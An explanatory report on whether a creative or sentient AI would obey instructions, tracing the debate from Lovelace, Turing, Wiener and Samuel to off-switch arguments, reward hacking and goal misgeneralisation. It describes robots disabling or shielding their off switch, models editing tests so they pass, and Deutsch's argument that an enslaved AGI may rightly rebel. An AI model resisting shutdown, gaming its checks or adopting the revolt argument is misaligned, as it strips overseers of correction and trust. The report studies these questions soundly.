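# Would a creative or sentient AI follow instructions, and is dangerous AI behaviour mostly human error?

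## The question and where it comes from

For almost as long as computers have existed, people have asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do what it is told, and who is to blame when it does damage. A common view is that computers carry out instructions, so a well-designed AI will too, and any failure is the fault of the people who designed, trained, instructed or supervised it badly. The opposing view is that a capable system can depart from what its makers wanted even when their instruction was clear. Some people who hold this view expect it most from a system that is creative, meaning it can find solutions its makers did not foresee, or sentient, meaning it can feel, so that things can go well or badly for it.

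The common view that AI will obey instructions and that people are to blame when it behaves dangerously rests on the premise that nothing comes out of a machine unless people put it in. If that is right, a machine cannot acquire a disobedient purpose on its own, and every failure is ultimately a human one. If the premise is wrong, or right only in a weak sense, obedience has to be measured case by case. "Human error" then also needs a clear definition, since it can mean either a mistake that competent practice would have avoided or any fault in something people built.

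In this report, an instruction is what a person tells a system to do or not to do, through words or settings; "directive" and "order" mean the same. The intention is what the person wanted, which the instruction may state badly or incompletely. The objective is what the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose a clinic manager tells a scheduling system to reduce waiting times because she wants patients to see a doctor sooner. If the system turns away new patients so that the recorded average falls, it has followed her instruction literally but not her intention, and its objective is a low recorded average. If she had also told it to accept every patient, turning some away would break a clear instruction, which is a different kind of failure and harder to blame on her.

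### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The premise dates back at least to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote in a memoir that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing discussed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as one of several objections to the idea that machines might think, and it has been called Lady Lovelace's objection ever since.

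Turing first narrowed Lovelace's objection by agreeing with Douglas Hartree, who had written a year earlier that her sentence does not rule out a machine that learns, and that the machines she knew of merely gave her no reason to expect one. Turing then took the best version of the objection to be that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what to expect, or had done so in a hurry and assumed, for example, that the voltage at two points was the same. He suggested that people who think surprise is impossible make a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

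This is a good answer to the charge that machines can do nothing new, but it is weak evidence about obedience. In Turing's own examples the machine did exactly what it had to do, and the error was in his prediction. A distinction he drew a few pages earlier is more useful for the present question. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" is a false output from a machine that is working properly. For example, a machine that generalises from past cases may sometimes generalise badly, even though nobody typed in the wrong answer.

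### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The argument took its modern form in 1960, when Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article adapted from a lecture of December 1959. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He wanted readers to reject all of what he called the attitude of the man in the street, which was that machines have no originality, that nothing comes out of them that people have not put in, and that they must therefore always remain open to human correction (Wiener, 1960).

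Wiener conceded that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know until too late that he ought to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, might be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

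Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. He therefore advised that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

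In the factory and the war game, though, the machine does what it was told, and someone chose the wrong goal. A defender of the common view could accept both stories and still hold that view. Wiener went further when he compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have governed the actions of their duller Roman masters. He named no case, and slaves have wishes of their own, which his opponent denied that machines have.

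That opponent was Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at International Business Machines (IBM), who published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the passage reprinted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that a machine puts out only what has been put into it, except when it occasionally malfunctions, which is roughly what Turing called an error of functioning. The intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

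Not everyone found the second alternative absurd. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of the field for *Fortune* magazine, Burck (1964) reported that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought people were no more and no less determinate than computers, programmed at birth by their genes and afterwards by what they took in. On their view, we cannot tell whether a machine has purposes just from knowing that its behaviour originates elsewhere, because human behaviour does too.

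According to its abstract, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opened with the statement that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his view. In draft comments on an early paper of Wiener's, he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also cited Wiener's own 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel thought this conclusion still valid, and attributed Wiener's change of mind to an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation.

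### One checkers program, two readings

Wiener's best evidence was Samuel's checkers (draughts) program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described how an IBM 704 computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote the program. Wiener and Samuel agreed on what the program did.

The program looked a few moves ahead, gave each position it could reach a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board,

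score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

where each f measured something like mobility or control of the centre and each w was its weight. A further term for the advantage in pieces stood apart. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program picked the 16 to use at any time and set their weights and signs for itself. To do so it compared the score it had saved for an earlier position with the score it reached a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier estimate had been too low, and the features that had counted in favour of the position deserved more weight. A version called Alpha, which kept revising its weights in this way, played against a version called Beta, which held its own fixed for the length of a game and took over Alpha's when Alpha did well enough.

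The learning procedure could not change the piece-advantage term. Samuel fixed its sign himself and called this, in effect, one of the instructions that define the task. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers and gets better at losing with practice. A footnote gives another reason for fixing the term. A program that learns only to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones might settle on a quantity that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly but have nothing to do with good play. Samuel had recognized and prevented a problem closely related to what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.

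For Samuel all this bore out his position: the goal, the list of features and the method of learning had come from him. He told Burck that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed allowed a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. For Wiener the same program showed originality, both in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy, and so escaped "completely effective control" by its maker. He came back to the case in a short book on cybernetics and religion. One may say that the designer built the machine's intelligence into it, Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, granted, and in one sense this is true. But the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits, and if Samuel had foreseen them all he should have had no trouble winning. (Wiener's account is that Samuel lost for a considerable period and then, with some instruction and practice,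 got the upper hand again; Burck wrote in October 1964 that the program now beat him consistently.)

Much of the quarrel is over what "put in" means. People can be said to put something into a machine if their choices caused it or, more strictly, only if they chose it. Samuel's choices caused the weights that Alpha arrived at, but he did not choose them. Wiener was right that this allows behaviour no one foresaw, but he had not shown disobedience. The checkers program made only legal moves and kept to the goal Samuel had set, even when its moves were surprising.

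### How developers make and instruct a present-day model

At the start of the 1959 paper, Samuel described training a randomly connected network through reward and punishment. He thought this approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines but that practical devices were a long way off, and he preferred a system designed to learn "only certain specific things". Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much closer to the network than to the system he preferred.

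A developer begins with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, set at random. Software feeds it passages of text, and for each passage the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the network gave the actual next token probability p, the error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict the text, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone writing rules for them. The text also includes examples of people following orders and evading them.

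The model produced by this stage continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or write ten more like it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the conversations they want, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and the software adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings, from a second model that imitates such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Quite different internal habits can earn the same reward, so the procedure does not guarantee that the model learns the habit the developer intended. The learned habit may match the developer's intention in every training case but depart from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

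Most people's instructions enter only after that. A company that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions for it, and a user types a request. The model receives both as text, in the same stream as any documents or web pages it has to read. A model that also has tools and chooses its own steps towards a task is called an agent. Settings outside the model also limit what it can do. For example, it cannot simply log in to an account without the password, whatever its instructions are.

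The computer that Turing described had a part called the control, which ensured that instructions were obeyed correctly and in the right order. He wrote that "the control is so constructed that this necessarily happens". The chips that run a language model still work this way, carrying out each multiplication as ordered. But the sentence "do not delete these files" is part of the input to the calculation, not an instruction that the chips carry out. Whether the model acts on it depends on a tendency produced by training, which may be very strong without being a guarantee.

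The broad part of Samuel's premise therefore still holds. No magic is involved; people chose the network, the text and the reward, and they decided to release the result. But his account of where apparent intentions come from is in doubt. A model's objective need not be one that a programmer specified in advance. It also need not follow from such a specification by rules that a programmer wrote, because there are no such rules for most of what the model does.

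Samuel had also assumed that control would keep pace with ability. He told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seemed to require a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it was to simulate, so the teacher would stay in control. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Developers have since found a way to produce capable networks without first understanding how they work, which undercuts his assumption as much as copying the brain would have. Turing had allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its builders cannot properly describe how, because their method was "largely experimental".

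### Intelligence, creativity and sentience

Intelligence, creativity, consciousness and will are separate properties, though people often speak as if a machine that became clever enough would also become inventive, then conscious, then wilful. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals over some range of situations. Creativity, as defined above, depends on whether the solutions go beyond what the makers foresaw. Newell and Simon similarly described creation as "effective surprise", in the creator as well as in others. By that measure the checkers program was creative in a small way, and Wiener's case does not require it to have felt anything about winning. Conversely, an animal can suffer without inventing anything.

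Sentience is also much harder to establish from outside. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quoted, argued in 1949 that no machine could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, but could only signal such feelings artificially. Turing replied that anyone who insists on being the machine to know whether it thinks should, by the same reasoning, doubt that other people think. He said people usually avoid this problem by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was defending conversation as a test of thinking. His reply does not show that a machine that talks well has feelings, and he did not claim to have solved the mystery of consciousness.

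It is also not obvious that having feelings would make a machine less safe. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He worried that a computer has no emotional basis and pursues only its assigned problem, whereas a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody anticipated.

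## Would a creative or sentient machine obey? The arguments

Samuel argued that a machine could not have a will of its own because everything in it came from its programmer. People who now argue that AI would obey can accept that nobody specifies most of what a trained model does, and still maintain that the model has no reason to disobey. Their opponents reply that almost any task gives it a reason to.

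### Drives that nobody built in

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so in their view it provides the means but not the goal. They add that animals got the drives people fear in a machine, to survive and to dominate, from natural selection, which no AI system has gone through. They do expect AI to cause harm, for example as a weapon, but write that "we will have only ourselves to blame" if it does.

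LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These cases show that an intelligent creature need not seek dominance, but they leave open whether a machine could have some other reason to resist the people in charge of it.

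The premise about evolution is also less reassuring for language models than it was for the systems of 2019. Language models did not evolve, but they learned from text written by humans, who did, and that text contains many examples of people trying to stay alive and hold on to power. A model could learn such behaviour without anyone intending it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the standard reply in an online exchange with LeCun and Zador soon after their article appeared. He asked them to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If p is the probability that a person switches the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the person. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore press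 the button whenever p is above zero, however small.

The robot has to stay on to fetch the coffee or do nearly any other task, and this calculation doesn't involve fear, hatred or a wish for power. Staying on is what researchers call an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues as a means to something else.

Zador objected that attacking people would be a risky way to fetch coffee, since they might retaliate. LeCun objected that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, any more than a carmaker would leave out the brakes. Both objections amount to adding a penalty, c, for pressing the button. The robot's expected reward for pressing is then 1 − c, so it presses only if c is less than p. If the designer sets c at 1 or more, it never presses. Russell's result therefore holds for the goal as he wrote it, and LeCun is right that a designer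 can change that goal.

But a penalty for harming people would not stop a robot from blocking access to its off switch. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around the switch without harming anyone, and Russell pointed out that people are trying to prevent that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

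LeCun expected designers to correct a bad objective when its effects showed, as societies do with laws, though he did not claim they would think of everything. He thought correction would be easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell cited the same example for his own side, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

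The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will notice a bad objective and repair it in time. LeCun assumes that the machine won't stop them, but the coffee example calls this into question. He was also confident because essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, and it then carried out its task and could not depart from what it had learned. This is much less reassuring now that developers build agents.

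Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took part in the exchange and later put Russell's point more generally. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that any system that has to work out how to reach a goal must form subgoals, and that understanding and controlling its surroundings will help with many of them. He imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear what they count as harm. The AI might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle. Bengio agrees with LeCun and Zador that nobody should build a survival instinct into a machine, but he does not think leaving it out is enough.

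### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Bengio's climate machine seems to make a stupid mistake, since any intelligent listener would know that the request did not include killing people. Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, used this idea to argue that an intelligent machine would obey. He challenged a scenario in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward.

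In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued roughly that an AI nobody can stop must be extremely intelligent, and so will know that its own reasoning can go wrong. He argued that when its programmers protest that they never meant the dopamine drip, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case. If it carries on anyway, it is acting as though it were infallible while knowing that it isn't. Loosemore thought such a large contradiction would spoil the rest of its thinking too, so the machine could never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

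Loosemore blamed the scenario on the assumption that an AI stores its goals as explicit statements, scores every possible state of the world by desirability, and pursues the state with the highest score. He contrasted this with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. Motivation in such a system would depend on a lot of context, so no single badly worded goal could determine its behaviour. He observed that nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the logical kind, and that the roughly seven billion humans alive were of the swarm kind.

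Loosemore also proposed a safeguard he called checking code, which would compare the machine's plan with what the programmers said they wanted before the machine acted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had considered something similar and thought it a very good idea, but he warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers first would not check about the rewiring. In a longer version of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he added that Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong only because its imaginary designer ranked efficiency above the check.

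Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had already replied to an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that an intelligent machine may understand exactly what people want and still not act on it, because understanding a wish does not make it the machine's own goal. He also argued that programmers cannot leave this problem for the finished machine to solve. They have to write the goals of an early version that is too simple to understand what they mean, and those goals shape everything it later becomes.

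Humans have understood the process that gave them their desires without adopting its purpose. They know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, as MIRI put it in a technical agenda, but they still use contraceptives.

Bensinger identifies a weak step in Loosemore's argument. The programmers' protest shows that they wanted something other than maximum pleasure, but not that the machine was wrong about how to maximise it. A machine can doubt all its beliefs about the world and still have no reason to replace its goal with someone else's. The contradiction arises only if the machine already has the goal of doing what its programmers meant, and the dispute is about whether people can give it that goal.

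Loosemore's proposed design survives this criticism, because a machine that ranks the check above everything else will ask before it acts. His critics doubt that engineers can get this right for every case, including those they have not thought of. One commenter on his essay pointed out that the dopamine drip was meant only as an illustration, so guarding against it leaves many other failures possible.

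Capable language models gave both sides a way to test their views. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that someone may fail to do what you intended either because your instruction doesn't capture what you want, or because they don't want to follow an instruction that does. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that the first had turned out easier than they thought. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what its users meant, even when that differed from the literal meaning of their words. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

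This supports Loosemore's argument about literal-mindedness. A language model has no explicit list of goals and interprets a request in the context of the whole text, so it is closer to his swarm than to the logical machine he criticised. But he also predicted that swarm systems would be "inherently stable", and good comprehension does not establish that, because a model could understand an instruction perfectly and still act on some other tendency that training had rewarded.

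Barnett also clarified that the genie in Bensinger's essay pursues the goal in its code too exactly, against its programmers' intentions. Readers often mistake this for a genie that understands an order and then defies it. A defender of the common view could call the genie's behaviour the result of a programming mistake, but if nobody knew how to write the goal correctly, it is "human error" only in the wide sense.

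### Deutsch on creativity

Bensinger and Loosemore both discuss machines with goals that people gave them. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks that a truly creative machine would not keep such goals. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. His argument, as Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and in later conversation gave it, runs as follows:

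1. Nobody can know in advance what knowledge a new problem will require.
2. If its makers close off some ideas to a machine, it will therefore sooner or later meet a problem it cannot solve.
3. Objectives are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them as it goes along.
4. So the makers of a creative machine cannot fix its objectives, including the objective of obeying them.

He illustrates the first two steps with electricity. Someone in 1900 who wondered how the world would generate enough electricity in 2000 would not have thought of the properties of the uranium atom. A machine in 1900 that could not think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

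Programmers have improved chess engines by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead, or refuse to play at all. Deutsch calls ordinary programs "Totally Obedient Morons", a phrase he takes from elementary introductions to computing, and says that an AGI would be a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He also doubts that developers could produce an AGI by training it to meet a testable objective, because a test of disobedience is a paradox, since refusing to take the test would itself be disobedient.

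The main philosophical objection to Deutsch's argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. If Bostrom is right, a highly inventive machine could have obedience as its final goal, just as it could have making paper clips.

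The psychologist Steven Pinker pressed Deutsch on this point on Walker's podcast, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker could see why a creative machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should need no limits on its goals. He thought people could ask it to find a new melody or a new cure without it craving freedom in every part of its existence. Deutsch answered that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. A machine looking for a new source of electricity, for example, needs values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and the sun. If it cannot change those values, he said, it will eventually reach a dead end.

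Steam and sunlight, in Deutsch's example, are means of generating electricity, and a machine can change its mind about them without changing its final goal. He needs the stronger claim that a creative mind must also be able to revise its final goals. He believes this because he thinks moral ideas improve through criticism, as scientific ones do. A follower of Hume will ask what standard the machine could use to criticise its final goal, if not that goal itself. Deutsch would say that its standards are open to criticism too. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the question.

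The history of human invention is evidence against the strong form of Deutsch's conclusion, because it shows that creative minds can obey. Deutsch himself mentioned that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crosswords. The British codebreakers who had those skills worked in secret and under wartime discipline, and most of them did as they were told while inventing things nobody had foreseen. Deutsch can still claim that nobody can guarantee obedience. He makes this weaker claim in his essay, where he says that without running an AGI, there is no way to prove from its initial state what it will never think.

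He does not expect most AGIs to turn on people, either. He told Pinker that perhaps one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and that people could do better with AGIs if they took the problem seriously.

Deutsch's argument also depends on how he uses the word "creative". When Pinker asked why an AI system could not serve people happily forever, Deutsch replied that he "wouldn't call it general". By this definition an obedient AGI is impossible, and the argument does not apply to inventive systems that fall short of his standard. Samuel's checkers program was creative in the more ordinary sense used in this report, and it followed its rules.

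Creativity in this ordinary sense is more weakly connected to disobedience. A system that searches more widely will find more ways of carrying out an instruction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. Bengio sees the same pattern in corporations. Society tells them to maximise profit within the law, as a rough substitute for providing useful goods, and more powerful corporations are more likely to find loopholes that satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Orthogonality does not prevent this, because a system can keep the same goal while pursuing it in worse ways.

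Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. LeCun and Zador rely on much the same idea when they say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This idea allows for both an obedient genius and a murderous one, and we can't use it to predict which one a given training method will produce.

### Sentience

People who worry about a sentient AI often treat three questions as one: whether a machine would need feelings to disobey, whether feelings would give it interests that conflict with its instructions, and whether it would be wrong to make a machine that has feelings and wants to serve.

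Feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to disobey. Russell's robot disables a person because it calculates a higher score for doing so, and the calculation would be the same whether or not the robot felt anything. A machine might also enjoy music and have no tendency to depart from its instructions.

Any sentient machine has interests, but whether they conflict with its instructions depends on what it has feelings about. If it suffered during long tasks, it would have an interest in stopping, which would conflict with an instruction to carry on. There would be no conflict if it enjoyed them. A feeling could also make the machine disobey only if it affected the machine's choices. In animals, evolution tied feelings closely to survival, which is one reason Bengio warns against the fascination with building human-like machines that have emotions and perhaps consciousness.

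Deutsch expects every AGI to be sentient. He told Pinker that subjective experience is part of what "general" means, because nothing goes on in the human brain except computation. Pinker replied that a system could have a general ability to solve problems without feeling anything. They did not resolve the disagreement, and no accepted test could show which of them is right. A later section describes experiments on models that claim to be conscious. These experiments can show how such claims correlate with behaviour, but not whether the models feel anything.

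The ethical question is whether it is right to build a sentient servant at all. Deutsch argues that it would be wrong to build an AGI with a compulsion to play chess, just as it would be wrong to bring up a child so that he could never decide for himself how to live. In his view, such an AGI would be a slave and morally entitled to rebel. He thinks some would do so sooner or later. In an earlier essay that Gizmodo quoted, he warned that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He told Pinker that such a revolt is the most plausible way for an AGI catastrophe to happen.

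Haggstrom (2022) rejected the related argument that giving an AI our values would enslave it, because the same argument would condemn parents who bring up their children to share their values. This is a good reply to the claim that shaping another mind's values is always slavery. It is less effective against Deutsch, who objects to removing a mind's ability to question what it has learned, because parents who teach a child to be honest do not normally make her unable to think about whether honesty is right.

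The harder case is a machine that would serve gladly however much it thought about the matter. Pinker raised this possibility, and noted that people once made the same claim about human slaves, falsely. Philosophers have taken at least three positions on it:

- Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2012), argued that building such a servant can be permissible even if it counts as a person. It would be doing what it wants to do, and its makers would not have taken any other life away from it, since it would not otherwise have existed.
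- Joanna Bryson, in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), argued that people should avoid the problem. Robots are property, and their makers have a duty not to build any to which people would owe moral obligations.
- Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), argued that a machine with a moral status like ours should have a proper sense of its own worth and some freedom to explore other values. They imagined a conscious space probe that is delighted to fly into the Sun for the sake of science, and thought that its delight would not make it right to design it that way.

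A willing servant would obey, at least while it remained willing, so any objection to building one must rest on something other than the danger of revolt. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it is wrong to make a being that values itself too little. They propose giving machines self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, but a machine designed that way would sometimes refuse instructions.

Deutsch rejects the common view that a well-designed AI would do as it is told. Oddly, he would still hold the AI's makers responsible if the slave revolt he describes happened, because they had made slaves.

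### Whether anyone should want complete obedience

Obedience can also be dangerous, because a machine that obeys everyone obeys people who mean harm. Bengio considers this the simplest route to catastrophe. Once people know how to build a sufficiently powerful AI, a single person who wanted to kill on a large scale could tell it to find a way, and it would need no hidden goals to do terrible damage. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but that users found ways round its restrictions within months.

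Isaac Asimov saw the problem long ago. The first of his fictional laws of robotics, which LeCun and Zador cite, forbids a robot to injure a human being. The second requires a robot to obey people unless an order would break the first. Today's developers have written much longer documents for their models on the same general plan.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be helpful but to refuse seriously wrong requests, even from Anthropic. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions that no instruction can lift, such as a ban on helping someone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Beyond that list, Anthropic mostly relies on Claude's judgement in each case.

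Anthropic asks Claude to defer much more when people try to correct it. If people with legitimate authority want to pause Claude, retrain it or shut it down, it may object openly, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. For now, Anthropic ranks this above Claude's broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could end up with bad values without detecting them. Anthropic does not ask for complete submission, because the model would then be only as good as the people who control it.

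OpenAI relies more on rank. In the late-2025 editions of its Model Spec, it set out a chain of command that puts its own most basic rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. The model should refuse a request that conflicts with a higher rule. Text it comes across, for example on a web page, has no authority over it by default. OpenAI also tells the model not to pursue goals beyond those in its instructions and the Spec, and gives self-preservation, evading shutdown and acting as an enforcer of morality as examples of forbidden goals.

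Anthropic wants refusals to come partly from the model's own sense of right and wrong, while OpenAI prefers to derive them from ranked rules. A model with Anthropic's kind of discretion may do better in cases that no rule covers, but people will find it harder to predict.

Both companies allow a model to refuse an instruction but forbid it to resist correction. If a model openly declines a task, the people in charge can still give the task to someone else, change the model or switch it off, but a model that pretends to comply or interferes with the off switch takes that decision away from them. By this standard, a chatbot that refuses to help with a poison is working as its makers intended, even though it disobeys its user.

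## What formal models say about obedience and human mistakes

Russell's argument about the coffee robot was informal. Researchers have also built formal models, in which they specify a machine's goal, beliefs and options, then work out what it would choose. These models show which assumptions lead to disobedience, and some of those assumptions are human mistakes. The models can't be used to estimate how often real systems disobey.

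### When a shortcut pays

Reward hacking does not require any wish to disobey. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks and an automatic check scores the results. Honest work succeeds with probability p and then earns 1; otherwise it earns nothing. The model can also take a shortcut, such as editing the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. The shortcut earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d and costs the model L. On average, honest work earns p and the shortcut earns (1 − d) − dL, so the shortcut pays when

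(1 − d) − dL > p.

In a hypothetical example, the monitor catches one shortcut in ten and honest work succeeds one time in five. The shortcut then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1L, where L is the penalty, compared with 0.2 for honest work, so L must be above 7 to make honest work the better choice. If the task is impossible to do honestly, honest work has an expected reward of zero and L must be above 9. The incentive to take the shortcut is therefore greatest when honest work cannot succeed, which matters for the Hugging Face incident described in a later section.

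Better monitoring reduces the penalty needed. If the monitor catches half of all shortcuts, L only has to exceed 0.6 for the hard task and 1 for the impossible one. A developer can also reduce the penalty needed by rewarding an honest report that the task cannot be done. If such a report earns 0.5 and the monitor still catches only one shortcut in ten, L only has to exceed 4.

If the model finds the shortcut by chance often enough and the shortcut gets more reward on average, training will strengthen the habit, even if the model hasn't worked any of this out. An inventive model is more likely to find the shortcut.

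Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In an experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), three language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, and they gamed the tests about 90% of the time. The researchers built the environment for this experiment, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work.

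Some reward hacking is human error in the narrow sense, because a competent developer would not set an impossible task by accident or leave the tests editable. But to prevent all reward hacking, the developer would have to close every loophole the model might find, including those no person has thought of.

### The coin experiment

In reward hacking, a system exploits a faulty score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct score.

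Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. They trained an agent until it reliably reached the coin, then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, moving right had led to the coin, so the agent would have earned the same reward whether its objective was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

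The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to check that the agent was not heading for it. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing beside the wall. The part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated them had learned different wrong objectives.

A character that runs to the right will collect many coins by accident, so the number it collects is a poor measure of what it has learned. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the moved coin but still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

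Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a badly specified reward. A system that exploits a bad reward scores high on it, while their agent scored low on the same reward it was trained with. A penalty like L would not have helped, because the agent did nothing wrong during training.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

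This remedy is easy for someone who already knows which two things the agent has confused. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape, although nothing in the reward favoured either.

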